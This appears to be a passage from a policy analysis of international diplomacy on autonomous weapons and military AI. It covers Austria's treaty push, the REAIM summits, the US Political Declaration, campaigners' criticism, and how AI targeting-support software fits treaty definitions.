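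Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat in Geneva, had taken much the same line a year earlier in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024). He cited the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration as signs of growing interest, and credited the Declaration with adding "a dimension of practical implementation". But he did not expect soft law (norms without legal force) to stop states from pushing the boundaries further. He also suggested how voluntary standards might become binding. NATO had published principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and Bilgeri thought it only logical to extend globally the standards that states with advanced weapons apply to themselves.

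Like Austria, the European Union supports different tools for military AI and autonomous weapons. In February 2025 it welcomed the Paris Declaration and supported work on principles for military AI, while describing the two-tier approach as a path to possible prohibition and regulation of autonomous weapons. However, the EU statement did not demand a treaty. Austria's demand for one exposes it to criticism from its allies.

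### Whether voluntary texts help or hinder a treaty

The criticism began at the Hague summit. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the US text among the weakest proposals any state had made in the UN discussions. The coalition objected that the text did not ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or weapons that target people, and that it set no limits on time, area or scale of force. The coalition found the Call equally vague and complained that the hosts and the United States had presented both texts at the closing ceremony, too late for participants to engage with them. It saw both texts as resistance to the growing momentum towards a treaty.

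Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the coalition, was blunter. A few days after Austria's Vienna conference, he argued in the group's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) that non-binding texts of this kind "only pave the way for a future of automated killing".

Austria agrees with the campaigners that voluntary texts fall short, but not that they get in the way of a treaty. The evidence on the second point is mixed. Support for negotiating on the Geneva draft grew from 42 countries to more than 70 in the year to September 2026, and Austria endorsed the Pathways in that same year. REAIM may have had nothing to do with the growth, since Austria and its partners were lobbying directly for negotiations. Still, the growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that governments were settling for declarations.

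Russia's conduct also does not fit the campaigners' account very well. Russia blocked stronger language at the Review Conference of November 2026, but the REAIM organisers had not invited it to the summits of 2023 and 2024. It could hardly have argued that its support for a REAIM text made a treaty unnecessary.

The United States is a better example for the campaigners. Klare describes it as the leader of the states that prefer voluntary constraints, and it wrote the Political Declaration. In *State Department response to Breaking Defense* (2023), however, US officials called the Declaration "complementary to, but independent of" the Geneva talks, where they would keep promoting a separate US proposal. Stop Killer Robots itself pointed out that the United States had opposed binding rules long before it issued the Declaration, so the Declaration at most made an existing position easier to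 defend.

Officials involved in the talks have mixed views of political declarations. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on confidential interviews with representatives from every UN regional group. The interviewees generally thought that declarations could shape what states expect of one another and help prepare for binding rules. Several warned, though, that governments sometimes treat a declaration as the end of the process, and said that it needs a clear plan for what comes next.

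The REAIM texts offer no path to a treaty. Endorsers of the Blueprint agree that initiatives should complement one another, "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere, which commits nobody to a treaty. Austria pursues one through its UN resolutions and its proposals in Geneva, but other endorsers can stop at the declaration. Blanchard and Goussac judge the results of REAIM too general to have much effect on norms. If they are right, the texts give treaty negotiators little to build on, and states also have little basis for citing them as a reason to go without a treaty.

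The A Coruña summit also complicates the Austrian argument. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 but not the Pathways in 2026. If some governments hesitated because a voluntary text was becoming too concrete, as Afina reported, they are unlikely to welcome binding limits on targets, time and area. The REAIM process may be building momentum mainly among states that need little persuading.

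### Rival meetings and overlapping subjects

Klare described two meetings in spring 2024 as "dueling assemblies." The US-led plenary at the University of Maryland in March was devoted to voluntary measures, while the Austrian conference in Vienna in April would also consider binding ones. Alexander Kmentt, then Austria's disarmament director, told Klare that the Vienna meeting should encourage states to send their views to the UN secretary-general, who was preparing a report on autonomous weapons.

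Austria belonged to both camps, which the description of two camps leaves out. A month before it hosted the Vienna conference, it was expected to chair a working group under the Declaration. Klare also treats the Declaration as a set of constraints on autonomous weapons, which makes the overlap with Vienna look greater than it was. The policy disagreement was real, and the meetings produced different commitments. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Akin. Forty states later associated themselves with the chair's summary from Vienna, in which Austria affirmed a commitment to work for a legal instrument.

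Blanchard and Goussac raise the more serious concern that states may be keeping the two discussions too far apart. They found that governments set out to make the rules on autonomous weapons and military AI coherent, but ended up only trying to avoid duplication. The two subjects overlap most in software that helps people choose targets. Suppose a program proposes fifty buildings an hour as targets and an officer approves each one after a few seconds. A treaty that defines autonomous weapons narrowly would not apply, because a person made every decision, even though the officer may have contributed very little.

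There are still good reasons to keep the negotiations separate. Blanchard and Goussac acknowledge that the debate on autonomous weapons is more advanced and that no clear path has emerged for military AI as a whole, so joining the two could slow the treaty down. Their interviewees also saw a tactical reason, because treaty supporters appeared to be trying to keep involved a small group of mostly Western states that accept only the CCW as a forum for autonomous weapons.

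Blanchard and Goussac want governments to address the common problems openly in both discussions, though they do not propose merging the two. Austria has partly done this. In New York, it warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, and said that a treaty must not let states get round its rules through "nominal human input". It also favoured a broad view of what counts as an autonomous weapon, including on how close together the components must be. On that view, targeting software at a headquarters and a drone several hundred kilometres away might count as one weapon.

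Some decision-support software would then come under the treaty. But Austria discussed such software in its submission on military AI as part of that broader subject, and asked for guardrails to protect accountability and human agency. It did not explain where the treaty's rules would end and these guardrails would begin.
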